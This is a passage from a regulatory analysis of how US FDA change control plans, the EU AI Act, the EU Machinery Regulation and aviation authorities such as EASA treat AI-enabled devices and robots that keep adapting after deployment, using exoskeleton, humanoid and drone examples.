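A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually needs a new authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make changes that the FDA has approved in advance (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final text covers all AI-enabled device software, not just machine learning, but otherwise stays close to the draft.

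The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes. The following invented example shows how a plan for such software might work. In the description, the company commits to retraining the network that judges image quality on scans from more hospitals, without adding new types of users or new views of the heart. The test protocol sets aside 500 scans from patients absent from the training data. A new version passes only if it agrees with expert judgments at least 95% of the time and does no worse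 than the authorized version for any group of patients. In the impact assessment, the company weighs better guidance for patients who are hard to scan against the risk that the software accepts a poor image and a doctor misses a disease.

The exoskeleton that updates its weights could follow such a plan if it collected data by day, trained overnight and passed a fixed set of tests before using the new weights. The guidance allows automatic changes and changes that differ between devices. But the learning controller on the Citation jet updated itself too often for anyone to test each version. If an exoskeleton learned this way, its manufacturer would have to validate the update rule and its limits rather than each version. One such limit could be a certified region that the weights must stay within.

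The exoskeleton that adapts through memory never receives new weights or code, so the most natural reading is that its adaptation is not a modification and needs no change control plan. The manufacturer would have to show in the original application that the device is safe while it adapts. If the manufacturer later decided to load a standard record into the device's memory at every start, that would be a modification, because the manufacturer itself would be changing the device.

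### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment." The act's preamble describes adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets a system change while in use. Because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, the definition can cover both adaptive exoskeletons and a memoryless policy.

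Two stricter provisions apply to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the act calls a feedback loop. For example, a recruitment agent might record that graduates of one university do well and then select more of them. It then learns only from the people it selected, so it may never correct any errors in how it assesses the others.

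Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider also has to document the measures that keep the system compliant as it changes.

Suppose the documentation for the weight-updating exoskeleton allows learning to change the torque at each joint by up to 10%. An update within that range needs no new assessment. A 15% change was not foreseen, and it is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the act's requirements or changes the device's intended purpose. The act sets no maximum for the declared range, but a wider range requires more evidence.

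The act does not define "continue to learn," so it is unclear whether the exoskeleton with memory qualifies. If in-context learning counts, both provisions apply, and the provider can declare the expected adaptation in advance. If only changes to the weights count, neither provision applies, although the general requirements for accuracy and robustness still do. The purpose of the feedback rule supports the broader reading, because the recruitment agent's mistake can reinforce itself as easily through stored notes as through new weights.

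The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left these provisions unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists by purpose, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

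If a system's type and model were already on the market by the relevant date, it generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether an exoskeleton can change its own design by learning. Its list of technical specialties for notified bodies, the independent organizations that assess products, includes AI systems that "learn from their environment" and, under emerging technologies, agentic AI.

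### Self-evolving behavior in machinery

The 2026 amendment also removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements to machinery law that reflect the act's technical requirements, including the rule on feedback loops, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. They do not have to reflect Article 43(4), so machinery law's own definition of a substantial modification will apply to the factory robots.

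The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures. Learning within a range that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification. The definition does not mention changes that a machine makes to itself, so responsibility for unplanned learning is less clear.

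The regulation has specific rules for machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. The manufacturer cannot simply certify such a component itself, but must choose one of three procedures:

- A notified body examines one example of the design, and the manufacturer makes sure that each machine matches it.
- A notified body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system.
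- A notified body verifies each machine individually.

The first procedure is an awkward fit for machines that learn, because a hundred robots that match the approved design on delivery may differ from it and from one another a month later.

A safety function carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. A filter that stops the robot near people clearly qualifies, but a controller that only chooses a gait may not. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to put a filter with fixed rules around an adaptive policy. They can certify some conventional safety devices themselves if they follow harmonized standards, which are European standards that the Commission has recognized for this purpose.

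The regulation does not define "self-evolving." In an analysis published by Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire, a director at the testing company Intertek, argues that the term covers systems that learned before sale, even if their weights are frozen. On this reading, the rules would apply to any safety component with a trained neural network, including one with a memoryless policy. Intertek sells compliance services, so the broad reading would benefit its business.

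Other parts of the regulation favor a narrower reading that covers only behavior that changes after sale. Manufacturers must assess hazards that they can foresee at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior, and must control changes during its "learning phase." Even under this reading, the robot with memory could qualify, because its behavior evolves in use even though its weights do not. The categories that need a notified body refer to self-evolving "behaviour," while the design requirements refer to "behaviour or logic."

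If both robots count as self-evolving, the design requirements affect them differently:

| Requirement | Robot that updates its weights | Robot that adapts through memory |
|---|---|---|
| Assess hazards from the intended evolution | Cover the weights that learning may produce | Cover the behavior that feasible histories may produce |
| Prevent self-made changes to settings or rules that could cause a hazard | Applies directly, and a limit on the weights could help | Unclear whether a stored history is a setting or a rule |
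| Keep actions within a defined task and movement space | Applies regardless of the weights | Applies regardless of the memory |
| Keep data on safety decisions for one year | Needs a record of which weights were active | Needs the history behind each decision |
| Allow correction at all times to keep the machine safe | Restore earlier weights | Clear the memory |

The limit on movement is the clearest of these, because an engineer can enforce it without knowing how the robot adapts. Keeping the records also seems practical. Rapid Motor Adaptation uses 42 numbers per step. If the second robot logs that many four-byte numbers 50 times a second, a year of nonstop operation produces about 265 gigabytes. Engineers could then reconstruct any decision by feeding the logged history to the frozen network.

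The requirements are mandatory, but where current technology cannot fully achieve their aims, manufacturers must come as close as possible. The regulation exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. This exemption would cover many of the experimental robots in earlier sections, but not the same robots if they were sold to a warehouse.

### Missing guidance and standards

Manufacturers have little official help with these terms. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of an official guide on 5 November 2026. None of those chapters is devoted to AI safety functions, and the editors had not agreed on the draft that covers them. The regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027.

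Even the finished guide will not be binding. Officials at the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) said that it would offer examples and good practice, and that binding interpretation was up to the Court of Justice.

At the same meeting, a representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, although the Commission had requested standards for AI-powered safety features three months earlier, in January 2025. The representative suggested that few machines used AI-based safety systems. The consumer organization ANEC asked how the committees for machinery, AI and cybersecurity would avoid leaving gaps between their standards.

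Another delegate asked whether a manufacturer would need separate notified bodies for machinery and AI, and the Commission had no definite answer. Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main rules should reduce this overlap. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the change will involve a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery. Until those exist, manufacturers can show that they meet the new AI requirements by using the AI Act's standards, which are also late.

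### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Machine safety rules usually treat a complete stop as the safe state. The Machinery Regulation requires a control that brings the machine safely to a stop and then cuts power to its motors. A four-legged robot can lie down before its power is cut, but a humanoid that loses power while standing falls over.

The regulation also allows an operational stop, in which the motors keep their power, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A humanoid's balance controller has to keep working during such a stop, so there is a strong case for treating it as a safety function. If it is one and is also self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger a protective movement, such as a controlled squat.

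Robot standards address parts of this problem. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers functions such as protective stops and speed limits. ISO has also begun a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It applies to both legged and wheeled machines, whether or not their controllers adapt.

A robot's stop button needs more tests if its controller is adaptive than if it is memoryless. LocoFormer took a few seconds to adapt to a locked knee, so an engineer would have to test the button before the knee locked, during those seconds, and after the new gait had settled. For the robot that updates its weights, the engineer would also have to repeat the tests as the weights changed, or prove that no permitted update could make the robot fall when someone pressed the button.

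### Learning in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far written its guidance mainly for models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning dates from March 2024, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third issue among the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover AI that assists people or works with them, including supervised and unsupervised learning. Those terms describe how engineers train a model, so they do not specify whether training may continue in flight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

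Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with the committee's next meeting on 7 December 2026. The drafters have concentrated on models trained offline, so the first edition is unlikely to give manufacturers a way to certify models whose weights change in flight.

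EASA gave two reasons for regulators' caution in a 2026 paper. Engineers may be unable to describe learned behavior fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems, and learned systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in operating conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues raised similar objections in an earlier study for the FAA.

A rule that requires only frozen weights would exclude the learning controller on the Citation but admit a recurrent controller whose response changes with its memory. Neural-Fly is harder to classify because its network stays frozen while its coefficients keep changing. A regulator could treat those changes as ordinary adaptive control or as learning in flight. To decide what evidence to require, the regulator would have to consider everything that can change the drone's response, not just the weights.
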